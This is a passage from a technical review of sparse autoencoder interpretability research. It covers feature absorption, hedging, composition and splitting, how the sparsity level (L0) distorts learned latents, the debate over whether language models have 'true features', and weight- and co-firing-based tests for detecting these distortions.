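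Their larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random positive and negative correlations and a true L0 of 11. The features' base probabilities range from 0.345 for the most common to 0.05 for the rarest. They add up to only about 9.9, less than the true L0, so the step that correlates the features presumably raises some of them. An SAE with 50 latents recovered every feature at an L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was wrong to some degree, and the latents for common features were the worst.

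They then built an SAE by hand with the 50 correct directions, limited it to an L0 of 5, and compared the two on 100,000 samples. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73 and the correct one 4.88. The trained SAE reconstructed its inputs better, so minimizing this error was the wrong objective for recovering the correct directions.

### What the two theorems prove

Two theorems in the paper explain why this happens in a tied SAE with no biases. By Theorem F.1, if two perpendicular features sometimes occur together, and the SAE has two latents but only one may fire on each input, the SAE with the lowest expected error mixes the features.

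In the proof's numerical example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs, both features occur together on another 40%, and feature 2 never occurs alone. With correct latents, the SAE misses feature 2 on 40% of inputs, which gives an average error of 0.4. Pointing the first latent along $0.6f_1 + 0.4f_2$ instead lowers the error to about 0.154.

But feature 2 is a child of feature 1 in this example, and the calculation keeps the second latent fixed at $f_2$. If the first latent stays at $f_1$ and the second moves to $f_1 + f_2$ (scaled to length 1), the error is zero and the result is full absorption. A limit that is too low can therefore produce absorption or hedging, depending on how the features are related and whether there are spare latents to represent the combinations.

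Theorem F.2 extends the result to any number of features in a TopK SAE. Suppose that on some inputs latent $i$ fires and feature $j$ is present, but the TopK limit keeps latent $j$ off. Tilting latent $i$ towards $f_j$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ reduces the squared error on those inputs by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$, where $m_i$ and $m_j$ are the features' strengths. On all other inputs, the error rises by at most an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. The correct set of directions is therefore not a local minimum, which is consistent with the five-feature SAE that started at the correct solution and moved away from it.

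The theorem doesn't explain all the experimental results. Strengths are positive, so $m_i m_j$ is positive, and the argument predicts positive mixing for any two features that compete in this way. But the trained SAEs showed no mixing for uncorrelated features and negative mixing for anti-correlated ones. According to a remark after the proof, the sign follows the correlation, but the formula doesn't give that result. The decoder bias, which the trained SAEs have and the theorem leaves out, probably explains the difference. If the bias supplies the average amount of each feature, the latents have to account for deviations from the average, and the average product of two features' deviations has the same sign as their correlation.

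The condition in Theorem F.2 also holds whenever any input has more than $k$ active features. True L0 is an average, and a TopK SAE applies its limit to each input separately, so this can happen even when $k$ equals the true L0. A BatchTopK SAE can give more latents to inputs with more active features, which may be why the experiments recovered the features exactly at the true L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to apply to TopK SAEs too, but their theorem implies that a TopK SAE may need a limit somewhat above the true L0.

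### Why the usual plots can favour the wrong SAE

Papers on new SAE designs usually plot reconstruction error against L0 and treat the design with the lower curve as better. On such a plot for the 50-feature model, the SAE with the correct directions has higher error than the trained SAEs at every L0 below 11. The post *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion* includes the extreme case of an L0 of 1, where the trained SAE's latents have almost no relation to the features but its error is still lower. A researcher who invented a training method that always found the correct features would get poor results on these plots and might abandon it.

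The plots are misleading in this way only when the SAE's L0 is below the true L0. Once the SAE can use as many latents as there are active features, the correct directions reconstruct everything, so no mixture can do better. But nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, so a lower curve alone is weak evidence that an SAE's latents match the model's features.

### When L0 is too high

Too high an L0 also damages latents, for a different reason. Suppose two features have directions $f_1$ and $f_2$, and two latents have decoder directions $f_1 - 0.2f_2$ and $f_2$. These latents exactly reconstruct an input containing only feature 1 when their activations are 1 and 0.2, even though the first latent is wrong. This takes two active latents where the correct solution takes one, but if the limit allows two, training on reconstruction error does not favor the correct solution.

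The post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* tests SAEs on a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. An SAE with an L0 of 6 had slightly wrong latents, and in one with an L0 of 8, most latents were badly wrong. Neither had the systematic pattern seen at an L0 of 4, where all the other latents included some of the feature they were correlated with. In the 50-feature model, an SAE with an L0 of 18 still had many correct latents, while one with an L0 of 5 had none.

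Errors from too high an L0 are also easier to undo than errors from too low an L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered one SAE's L0 from 20 to 11 during training, and it learned the correct features. They raised another's from 2 to 11, and many of its latents were still wrong at the end. With JumpReLU SAEs, a wide range of penalty coefficients led to an L0 close to 11, so the choice of L0 may matter less for that design, at least on data this simple.

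The best L0 also depends on width. An SAE with 25 latents for the 50 features had its cleanest latents at an L0 of about 7.6, which is how many of the 25 most common features are active on average. Even at that L0, the latents contained some of the features that had no latent of their own. Setting L0 correctly removes only the mixing caused by the limit on how many latents may fire.

### The L0 of SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B

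To look for the same effect in language models, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B at many L0 values. They scored each SAE with k-sparse probes on more than 100 classification tasks. The probes did best at an L0 of around 200 in layer 5 of Gemma and layer 7 of Llama. At lower L0 values, accuracy fell and the decoder directions overlapped more, as they had in the toy models.

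They put the right L0 for layer 12 of Gemma at about 200 to 250. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100, and they conclude that researchers mostly use SAEs that are too sparse. They also found signs that no single L0 is right for every latent. At an L0 of 750, some latents in BatchTopK SAEs seemed to have become cleaner and others more mixed. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a separate threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0.

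These recommendations conflict with the first-letter experiments, where the letter latents in layers 0 to 12 of the same model had their best F1 scores at an L0 of about 25 to 50. Differences between the tests may explain part of this. The first-letter scores were based on the one latent that best matched a letter, while the probes on layer 12 could combine 16 latents. Such a probe can make up for a concept being spread over several latents, which would favour a higher L0. The SAEs also came from different training runs and designs.

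The evidence that a very low L0 harms SAEs on Gemma-2-2B is fairly strong, since the probes and the decoder overlaps both support this. The evidence for a true L0 near 200 is weaker. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the overlap measure is better at ruling out bad values than at finding the best one, and in layer 5 it was nearly flat over a wide range of L0 values.

### A penalty strong enough to merge a family

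HiPACE, the September 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues, uses "absorption" for a different event, in which one latent for a shared parent replaces the latents for its children. As noted earlier, if $k$ children are active and each has a unique part of length $\alpha$, this replacement lowers the loss once $\lambda$ exceeds $\alpha^2 k/(k-1)$.

For example, suppose "apple", "banana" and "pear" are all active and $\alpha = 0.5$. Three separate latents reconstruct the input exactly and cost $3\lambda$. A single "fruit" latent costs $\lambda$ but misses all three unique parts, for a squared error of $3 \times 0.25 = 0.75$. The totals are equal when

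$$3\lambda = 0.75 + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = 0.375 .$$

The separate latents have a lower loss than the "fruit" latent at $\lambda = 0.3$ (0.90 against 1.05), but a higher one at $\lambda = 0.4$ (1.20 against 1.15). When only one child is active, the separate latent always has the lower loss.

The theorem compares only these two options, so its threshold identifies the better of the two, which may not be the best solution available. A wide SAE could also have a composed latent for "apple, banana and pear", which would reconstruct the input exactly with a loss of $\lambda$, lower than that of either option. This would take many more latents, since eight fruits form 56 possible groups of three.

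Zhang and colleagues report that the predicted threshold was within 15% of the observed one in all 30 synthetic settings they tried. They calculated the loss for the two options on simulated inputs without training any SAEs, so this result mostly confirms the algebra. They also trained TopK SAEs in 16 settings, and in 12 of them the switch came within one step of the predicted limit on active latents. The other four settings all had 16 children, and the SAEs kept a latent for the parent alongside latents for individual children. Plascencia's SAEs never merged features.

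The language-model experiment used Pythia-160M and families of nouns from WordNet, a database that sorts words into categories. It compared each family's estimated threshold with how much better the SAE's decoder directions matched the parent than the children. Families with a higher threshold should keep their children separate, so the correlation should be negative. On 50 families, the correlation was −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11, after controlling for family size. On new families it was −0.61 and −0.91, and groups of randomly chosen words didn't reproduce the correlation.

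Zhang and colleagues had preregistered a different test, which measured how often one latent was the most active on all of a family's words and required a correlation of −0.6 or lower. The result was +0.41, in the wrong direction. They traced the failure to an effect of family size and then developed the new measure on the first 50 families, with a different version for each of the two layers. They disclose all this, and they fixed the new measure before testing it on new families. The second set of correlations is therefore a fair test of the new measure, though the original prediction still failed.

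It is also unclear how far the correlations reflect a threshold. The theorem's $k$ counts children active on the same input, while the estimate uses the number of words in the family, and a token rarely refers to an apple, a banana and a pear at once. After controlling for family size, the estimate depends mainly on $\alpha^2$, which measures how much the family's members differ. Members that differ more may simply be easier for an SAE to tell apart, without a sudden switch between solutions. Zhang and colleagues also added parent or child directions to the model's activations in layer 6, but both raised its preference for the parent category by the same amount, so that experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations either.

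They also argue that hedging can't explain their results, because the encoder and decoder directions of the latents they checked were closely aligned, with a median cosine similarity of 0.94. This argument assumes that hedging causes a mismatch between encoder and decoder. In the experiments of Chanin and colleagues, hedging changed both directions in roughly the same way, so one would expect close alignment from a hedged latent as well as from a correct one. Absorption, by contrast, should make the parent latent's encoder and decoder directions noticeably different.

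### Splitting, composition, absorption and hedging compared

Researchers usually find more splitting as SAEs get wider, but *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that a parent feature that splits in a wider SAE should reappear as a single latent in a still wider one, if the sparsity is chosen appropriately. The Gemma Scope SAEs show no sign of this for letters, since absorption kept increasing up to a million latents. However, they don't test the prediction directly, because their L0 values weren't chosen to meet the theory's condition.

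The table's entries for width and L0 draw on both measurements and the incentives worked out earlier. The measured trends for splitting and absorption come mainly from studies of spelling in Gemma 2.

| | Splitting | Composition | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Sparsity pressure, with latents to spare for narrower cases | Sparsity pressure, since one latent replaces several | Sparsity pressure, since the parent's latent can stay off or fire weakly | Squared error, when too few latents exist or may fire |
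| Required relation between features | A general feature with distinct narrower cases | Features that often occur together, even if independent | A child that never, or rarely, occurs without its parent | Any correlation, positive or negative |
| Encoder pattern | Each latent fires on its own narrower case | The composed latent fires on the combination, and latents for single features may switch off there | The parent's encoder has a negative amount of the child | The encoder includes some of the correlated feature |
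| Decoder pattern | Each latent writes its own narrower case | The composed latent writes the sum of the features | The parent's decoder is correct, and the child's also writes the parent | The decoder includes roughly the same mixture as the encoder |
| Effect of greater width | More splitting | More room for combinations, though tests with independent features found little sign of them | More absorption in Gemma 2, no consistent effect in GPT-2 Small | Less hedging |
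| Effect of higher L0 | Less splitting | Less incentive under a hard limit, once separate latents fit within it | Less absorption in Gemma 2, more in most GPT-2 Small tests | Less hedging up to the true L0, then errors of a different kind |

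## Whether composed and split latents are errors: the dispute over true features

Calling a latent composed, or saying that it has split too far, assumes that a different decomposition is correct. In a toy model, the experimenter chooses the features, so the correct decomposition is known. For language models, researchers disagree about whether a correct decomposition exists and what would make it correct.

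### Two readings of "the"

The disagreement starts from an observation by Bricken and colleagues. In their SAE with 512 latents, one latent responded to "the" in mathematical prose and made general mathematical words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely as the next token. Their SAE with 16,384 latents had separate, narrower latents for "the" in machine learning (which made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely), in abstract algebra and topology ("quotient" and "subgroup"), and in gravitation and field theory ("Lagrangian" and "spacetime").

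Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the model has many very specific "true features", and that those with related meanings point in nearly the same direction because they lead to similar predictions. On this view, each latent in a narrow SAE summarizes a cluster of features that the SAE can't separate, and an SAE of unlimited width would recover all the true features.

Till reads the same latents as combinations. He defines a true feature roughly as a direction that encodes a quantity with a reasonably clear single meaning, changes the model's output in an understandable way when it is changed, and is atomic, so the sum of two true features does not automatically count as a third. The model might then have one feature for "the", one for mathematical prose and one for physics writing, all nearly perpendicular. The SAE gives "the" in mathematics its own latent only because one active latent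 can then replace two. Narrower combinations, such as "the" with mathematical prose and topology, are rarer, so they appear only in wider SAEs.

| | Many fine features | Fewer atomic features |
|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Related latents point in similar directions because the model's features do | Related latents point in similar directions because they share a component |
| Wider SAEs | Splitting stops once every true feature has a latent | Splitting continues while further combinations are common enough to lower the loss |
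| Causal effects | Each fine latent has its own effect on the output | A fine latent's effect comes from the effects of its parts |

Much of the evidence fits both readings. Suppose "the", "mathematics" and "physics" are perpendicular directions of length 1. The latents for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and a tight cluster of separate features would look much the same. The different next-word predictions also fit both readings. In a one-layer model, the effects of two directions on the output scores roughly add up. If "the" raises the scores of nouns and "topology" raises those of topological words, their sum most raises the scores of words that are both, such as "subgroup". Ruling out a combination would require a latent whose effect differs from the sum of its parts' effects.

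Bricken and colleagues also saw latents merge as well as split when they widened the SAE. Merging would be expected if the wider SAE combined two features, but also if the narrower SAE had divided a cluster along different lines. They suggested that the many token-in-context latents might form a two-dimensional family, indexed by token and context, which is close to Till's account. But they also noted that the type of layer they studied is well suited to computing conjunctions, so the layer could really be computing "the in mathematics".

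A commenter under *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* pointed out a problem with taking the conjecture about unlimited width literally. An infinitely wide SAE could end up in the structureless extreme that Gao and colleagues describe, so the conjecture holds only if splitting levels off at some finite width.

A third possibility is that splitting reverses, as *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* predicts. In its illustration, an SAE with one latent learns a blend of "pet", "cat" and "dog". With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog", so no latent fires on both animals. With three, it learns "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately. However, the two-latent SAE already reconstructs each animal exactly with one active latent, so sparsity pressure does not favor learning the three features separately.

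Till proposed a more direct test, penalizing latents for pointing in similar directions. If the model's features form tight clusters, this should make reconstruction much worse. A commenter tried it on a one-layer model, using 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828 at a similar L0. This mildly supports Till, but it was a single quick run, and a good reconstruction score doesn't show that the combinations were gone.

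### Stitching SAEs of different widths

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. They tested completeness by "stitching", or adding latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one trained on the same activations. If a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, it carries information that was missing, but if reconstruction gets worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now includes it twice.

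Testing every combination would take too much computation, so they sorted latents by decoder direction. In the GPT-2 Small SAEs, a latent counted as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE was below 0.7. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the threshold was 0.4.

Of the larger SAE's 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match among the smaller SAE's 768. One of these responded to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of only about 0.3. On inputs where it fired, the smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.70 elsewhere. The larger SAE's error rose less, from 2.23 to 2.52. Adding all 657 latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's overall error is 18% lower (2.22 against 2.72), so these latents account for roughly half the difference.

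The remaining latents in the larger SAE resembled ones in the smaller SAE, and Leask and colleagues swapped them in groups. Swapping almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents. The researchers report in the main text that swaps reduced the error on average, but in an appendix that swaps generally increased it. Both could be true if a few swaps reduced the error a lot, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

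These results count against one part of Bricken and colleagues' conjecture, that a narrow SAE covers roughly what a wide one does, in less detail. They don't show which of the two readings is right, since Till also expected SAEs to miss features. The evidence for uniqueness was stronger when width was fixed, with 94% of latents having a match above 0.7 between GPT-2 SAEs of the same size.

### Splitting "Einstein" into parts

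To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a "meta-SAE", on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 Small SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and represented each direction as a sum of about four of them on average.

One latent that responds to Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test of such decompositions, GPT-4o-mini read descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and tried to pick the matching latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of similar size. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with its closest match in such an SAE, and retraining the encoder, made reconstruction only slightly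 worse.

Leask and colleagues conclude that small SAEs are incomplete and that many latents in large ones are compositions, so no single width gives canonical units. They advise choosing a width to suit the task and say they don't know whether canonical units exist at all. Their evidence comes from two language models and includes no very large SAEs.

There is good evidence that these latents can be divided, but this doesn't show that the model treats the parts as separate features. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. The rest could come from further parts that 2,304 meta-latents were too few to represent, or from something specific to each latent. For example, meta-latents for scientists, fame and German would fit Max Planck as well as Einstein, and a model needs to tell them apart.

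Bricken and colleagues' interpretation also predicts that such decompositions exist. If the model has a separate feature for each scientist and these features point in similar directions, a meta-SAE can use fewer active latents by learning a direction near the middle of the cluster, which a person would reasonably label "scientists". A model could also build a specific feature out of a general one, so that "labrador" is "dog" plus a component specific to labradors, while later layers still respond to "labrador" as a whole. The meta-SAE is also trained for sparsity, so its meta-latents may be combinations too.

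Some later work measures composition in ways that assume one side of the dispute is right. *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method, measures how similar each latent is to its nearest neighbour and treats high similarity as a lack of atomicity. On Bricken and colleagues' reading, very similar latents could be correct. *MetaSAEs* (2026) trains an SAE with a penalty on latents that a meta-SAE can decompose, and supports its claim of greater atomicity with two measures that don't rely on geometry. Its latents fire together less often, after adjusting for how often each one fires, and their descriptions score better. These checks are more independent, but "blue square" and "blue circle" latents never fire together and are easy to describe, so a composed SAE could also do well on both.

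### The same activations from different dictionaries

In statistics, a decomposition is identifiable if the data determine it. Barez and colleagues call an SAE identifiable if training recovers the true directions and activations, apart from unavoidable differences such as the order and scaling of the latents. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that accurate reconstruction is not enough by itself to choose between different explanations of the same data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which two features always occur together and no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

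Sparsity is supposed to supply the missing constraint. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives a classical condition based on the "spark" of a dictionary $D$, which is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. If

$$\operatorname{spark}(D) > 2m,$$

then an activation has at most one exact description that uses $m$ or fewer directions. If there were two, subtracting one from the other would give a linear dependence among at most $2m$ directions, which the condition rules out.

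This guarantee applies once the dictionary is fixed, and the dispute is about which dictionary to use. Take two colours and two shapes with four linearly independent directions. The dictionary of separate features has no linear dependence at all, so its two-feature descriptions are unique. The dictionary of combinations does have one, since

$$\text{blue square} + \text{red circle} = \text{blue circle} + \text{red square}.$$

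Its spark is therefore 4. This is more than twice the one direction it needs per input, so its descriptions are also unique. Both dictionaries reconstruct every coloured shape exactly.

Barez and colleagues add that descriptions can become ambiguous even within one dictionary when its directions are close together, which is probably unavoidable in language models. One workaround they describe is to fine-tune the model so that its activations are sparse sums of a fixed SAE's decoder directions. This makes the decomposition well defined, but it changes the model, so it doesn't reveal which features the original model had.

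Another response is to redefine identifiability. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that nobody can check whether an SAE has recovered the true concepts without already knowing them. It calls an SAE identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and activations. Researchers can test for this agreement, and it matters because two runs that disagree can't both be the definitive account. But agreement doesn't imply correctness, since every run might learn the same composed latent, such as "blue square".

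The same limitation applies to agreement between models. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs trained on two one-layer models with different random seeds, matching each latent in one SAE to the most similar latent in the other. The median correlation between the activations of matched latents was 0.72, against 0.46 for neurons. They took this as a sign that features exist beyond a single model. The-agreement suggests that the latents don't just result from chance in training, but both models learned from the same text, so frequent combinations in that text could appear as latents in both.

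### Letting the model's computation decide

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which describe statistical patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which the model's later computations use. In its version of the colour-and-shape example, later layers read colour and shape independently, but the SAE learns the combinations. The activations alone can't show that the combinations are the wrong features, because that depends on how later layers use the activations.

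A simpler example in the post shows how the rest of the network can help identify a direction. A layer with ten neurons approximates $x^2$, and the next set of weights uses only one direction in the ten-dimensional space. An SAE trained on the ten activations cannot single out that direction, but inspecting the next weights reveals it. In a larger network, many such computations would overlap, and finding the directions would be much harder.

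The post suggests choosing the features that make the model's causal graph as simple as possible, with few connections between features in different layers. A count for three colours and three shapes shows how this could settle the question (the numbers are an added illustration):

| Units in the next layer | Connections from 6 separate features | Connections from 9 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| One for each colour and shape | 6 | 18 |
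| One for each combination | 18 | 9 |
| Both kinds | 24 | 27 |

The separate features give the simpler graph if the next layer responds to colours and shapes separately, and the combinations do if it responds to particular combinations. In the last row the two sets are nearly tied, and a dictionary with all 15 features would need only 15 connections to the next layer. So even if the model's computation is the right standard for choosing features, the best set may include both "blue" and "blue square", and such a set isn't atomic in Leask and colleagues' sense.

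A commenter under the post argued that an SAE can be useful even if it breaks features down differently from the model, because an analyst may be able to piece together the model's version from its later computation. One of the post's authors replied that the same argument would justify using individual neurons, since every feature is a combination of neurons, and that this piecing together is the whole purpose of a decomposition. The commenter answered that "red square", unlike a neuron, is a concept people can understand. On this view, the choice between "red square" and "red" hardly matters, because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later features together give the effect of "red". That is reasonable when there are two shapes, but an analyst with a hundred latents for "the" would first have to find them all.

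Another commenter suggested intervening on a direction and checking whether the output changes as expected. This test can expose a pattern in the data that the model ignores. It is less useful for deciding between "red" and "red square", because changing either would affect the output. Someone else in the thread said that a direction merely close to a true feature could also pass the test.

The definition of a feature as a direction that the model uses is open to challenge. In his 2024 post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith examines the claim that all of a model's mechanisms can be usefully described in terms of "atoms", meaning linear directions with specific functions. A mechanism that is hard to express this way would count against the claim, and if there are many, there may be no complete list of true features for SAEs to recover.

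### When two latents count as the same feature

Comparisons between SAEs also depend on what "the same feature" means. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) compare three measures in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*: whether two latents write the same direction (decoder similarity), whether they fire on the same inputs (activation similarity), and whether removing them changes the output in the same way (causal similarity).

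They prove that activation similarity and decoder similarity can disagree completely, even when both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. Two latents can write the same direction but never fire together, or always fire together but write perpendicular directions. Causal similarity can differ from both. If the output depends linearly on the activation, causal similarity equals activation similarity multiplied by the cosine similarity between the latents' effects on the output. Two latents with perpendicular decoder directions can therefore be causally identical if both directions have the same effect on the output.

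Decoder similarity and activation similarity can differ when a latent splits. Suppose one latent splits into four that have the same decoder direction as the original, and each takes a quarter of its squared activation. Each has a decoder similarity of 1 with the original but an activation similarity of only $\sqrt{1/4} = 0.5$. Leask and colleagues matched latents by decoder direction alone, so their method would treat all four as counterparts of the original. In their data, however, the two measures were closely related, with an $R^2$ of 0.87 between the SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents for pairs with a decoder similarity above 0.5.

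Suvorikova and colleagues also model absorption as a difference between two SAEs. The first has separate latents for a general and a specific feature, while the second has a specific latent that has absorbed part of the general one. Their method estimates how much of the general latent's activity has moved to the absorbing latent. But the comparison alone doesn't show which SAE describes the model more accurately.

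### Whether absorption depends on the dispute

These objections seem to apply less to absorption because some of the evidence for it comes from outside the SAE. Spelling determines whether "short" starts with S, a probe detects the letter in the activation, and the ablation described earlier shows that the model uses what the absorbing latent writes along the probe's direction. An analyst who labels the main latent "starts with S" will therefore be wrong about "short" whichever decomposition is correct.

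A composed latent does not necessarily cause such a mistake. "Blue square" is an accurate label for a latent that fires on blue squares, even if the analyst would have preferred separate latents for "blue" and "square". If the SAE also has a latent that seems to represent "blue" but does not fire on blue squares, the analyst can use the absorption test, with a probe for "blue" as the reference.

Showing that the SAE has missed one of the model's own features requires more evidence. A person chose the concept "starts with S", and the probe finds a direction that predicts it, but the model may not use that direction. As a commenter under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* pointed out, the best direction for reading a feature and the best one for changing it without side effects are the same only when features are perpendicular. Ablating the probe direction also removes part of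 any other feature that overlaps with it. The experiment also used spelling prompts, so it doesn't show that the model uses the first letter in ordinary text.

The parent may also not be the more basic feature. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) models general features as linear combinations of specialized ones, and attributes absorption partly to SAEs recovering sparse, non-overlapping features more easily. On this view, the "short" latent is more basic, and "starts with S" is a sum over many words. The probes give some evidence for a general feature, because they identify the first letter of words that were not in their training data, so S-words must have something in common. But this could be a component shared by the features for individual words. The attention layers that copy the letter to the end of the prompt may offer a better test. If they use the same direction for every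 S-word, the letter functions as a single feature in the model's own computation.

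## Detecting the distortions without labelled concepts

The first-letter tests require a label for every token, and most concepts have no such labels. Chanin and colleagues single out bias and deception as cases where a gap in a latent's firing would matter, but nobody can label every instance of deception in a large body of text. Several other tests use only the SAE's weights and a record of which latents fire on a text, both of which researchers can get without labels.

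### Comparing weights

The following comparison is an added calculation and comes from no paper. It uses two features with perpendicular directions $f_1$ and $f_2$ of length 1. Under full absorption, with feature 1 as the parent, the main latent has encoder $f_1 - f_2$ and decoder $f_1$, and the absorbing latent has encoder $f_2$ and decoder $f_1 + f_2$. The cosine similarity of the two decoders is

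$$\frac{f_1 \cdot (f_1 + f_2)}{1 \times \sqrt{2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71,$$

and that of the two encoders is $-0.71$ by the same arithmetic. Each latent's encoder also has a similarity of only 0.71 with its own decoder.

For composition, the table uses the three-latent scheme from the discussion of Till's argument, with one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both. The table's hedging case assumes that the latent for feature 2 also includes feature 1, at a quarter of feature 2's weight, in both its encoder and decoder.

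| Pair of latents | Decoder with decoder | Encoder with encoder | Own encoder with own decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct latents | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Absorption: main and absorbing | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Composition: "both" and "1 only" | 0.71 | 0 | 1 and 0.71 |
| Composition: "1 only" and "2 only" | 0 | −1 | 0.71 and 0.71 |
| Hedging: feature 1 and the mixed latent | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1 and 1 |
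| Correct latents for features that overlap by 0.71 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0.71 and 0.71 |

Decoder similarity alone can't separate absorption from composition. The mismatch between a latent's own encoder and decoder can't either, because the "1 only" latent in composition has the same weights as the main latent in absorption. The cosine similarity between the pair's two encoders does separate them, since it is −0.71 for absorption and 0 for composition. A hedged latent's encoder and decoder agree perfectly, so comparing them doesn't distinguish it from a correct latent.

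The pattern in the last row is the hardest to interpret, because correct latents can produce it too. To respond to one feature and not another, an encoder has to be perpendicular to the other feature's direction. If the model had two features with directions $f_1$ and $f_1 + f_2$, correct latents for them would have exactly the weights that absorption produces. The "country" and "starts with C" example at the start was a milder case, with a cosine similarity of 0.6 between the two decoders, −0.6 between the two encoders, and 0.8 between each latent's encoder and decoder. Since features in a language model probably overlap, these similarities can suggest absorption but can't establish it.

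The pattern is also much fainter in practice. The "short" latent in Gemma-2-2B writes about eight times as much in other directions as along "starts with S". If the main latent's decoder were exactly the "starts with S" direction, its encoder could stay off on that word by subtracting only about an eighth as much of "short" as it has of "starts with S". The two latents' decoders would then have a similarity of 0.12 and their encoders −0.12, while the main latent's own encoder and decoder would still have a similarity of 0.99. Lowering that similarity to 0.71 would take about 70 such absorbed words, all with perpendicular directions. Even the median of 0.94 that Zhang and colleagues reported for their latents would be consistent with about nine.

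The comparison takes very little compute. Checking one latent against an SAE with 16,000 latents takes 16,000 dot products for the encoders and as many for the decoders, and it requires no text or language model. It doesn't work on a tied SAE, which uses the same direction for a latent's encoder and decoder.

### Counting which latents fire together

Records of when latents fire can distinguish some of the cases that weights can't. Correct latents for two overlapping features both fire when both features are present, whereas a fully absorbed pair never fires together. In the four-feature toy model, the main latent fires on 20% of inputs and the absorbing latent on 5%. If they fired independently, they would fire together on 1% of inputs, but they never fire together.

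Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) developed a general version of this count in *Compositionality and Ambiguity*. They ran SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B on text and recorded which latents fired on each token. For every pair, they compared the number of joint firings with the number expected if the latents were independent, which is the product of their firing rates. To find groups, they scored each pair by its Jaccard similarity,

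$$J = \frac{\text{tokens on which both latents fire}}{\text{tokens on which at least one fires}},$$

and drew a graph with latents as points and scores as links. They then removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 latents. Most latents ended up alone, and the rest formed clusters. Joint firing became rarer as SAEs got wider, and the clusters became smaller.

The clusters can help correct a wrong label. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, Clarke and colleagues found a latent for each day of the week and an eighth that, from its strongest activations, looked like a second Tuesday latent. It fired alongside any of the day latents when the token had no leading space, as in "Monday" at the start of a line. They call this composition because several latents fire at once and their meanings combine, which is the opposite of a composed latent.

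Absorption has the reverse effect on the graph. In the toy model, correct parent and child latents would have a Jaccard similarity of $0.05/0.25 = 0.2$, and absorption reduces it to zero. A method that looks for strong links will therefore leave the absorbing latent out of the group it belongs to. Clarke and colleagues may have found an example in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, where a cluster of latents responded to "two" to "ten" but not to "one". The latent most similar to a probe they trained for number words responded most strongly to "one" but rarely fired with the latents in the cluster. They suggest absorption as a possible explanation, though they didn't test it by ablation.

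Composed latents leave the same gap. In a toy experiment in *Broken Latents*, chanind and Till (2024) trained an SAE with eight latents on four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs. Of the four spare latents, two died, one became a duplicate, and one learned the sum of features 0 and 1. The latents for those two features stayed off whenever the combined latent fired. This is a clearer case of composition between independent features than the tests described earlier, although it comes from one very small SAE.

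Most pairs that never fire together have a simpler explanation. The latents for "short" and "silver" can't fire on the same token, because a token is only one word, and many topics rarely occur together. Rare latents can also fail to coincide by chance. In samples of about two million tokens, which Clarke and colleagues used, two latents that each fire on one token in a thousand would coincide about twice on average if they fired independently, and about 13% of the time they wouldn't coincide at all. For a main latent that fires on 5% of tokens and a specific one that fires on one in 10,000, the expected number is about ten, so finding none would be good evidence that something prevents them from firing together. Counting requires one pass of the text through the model and the SAE, plus storage for the counts.

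### Follow-ups for a suspicious pair

If two latents have overlapping decoders and never fire together, one can tell absorption from composition by removing the specific latent's decoder component along the main latent's decoder, then looking for inputs that contain the leftover direction without the main one. In the two-feature case, the leftover direction is $f_2$ under both distortions. Under composition, feature 2 also occurs without feature 1, so there should be such inputs, and often another latent that fires on them. Under absorption, feature 2 is the child and rarely or never occurs without feature 1, so there should be almost no such inputs.

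Ablation can then show whether the model uses the shared part, as it did for "short". Without a probe, the main latent's decoder direction can replace the probe direction, because absorption leaves the decoder direction correct in the toy models. One can remove the component along this direction from the specific latent's output. If this changes the model's predictions in the same way as ablating the main latent does elsewhere, the specific latent has probably taken over part of the main latent's role.

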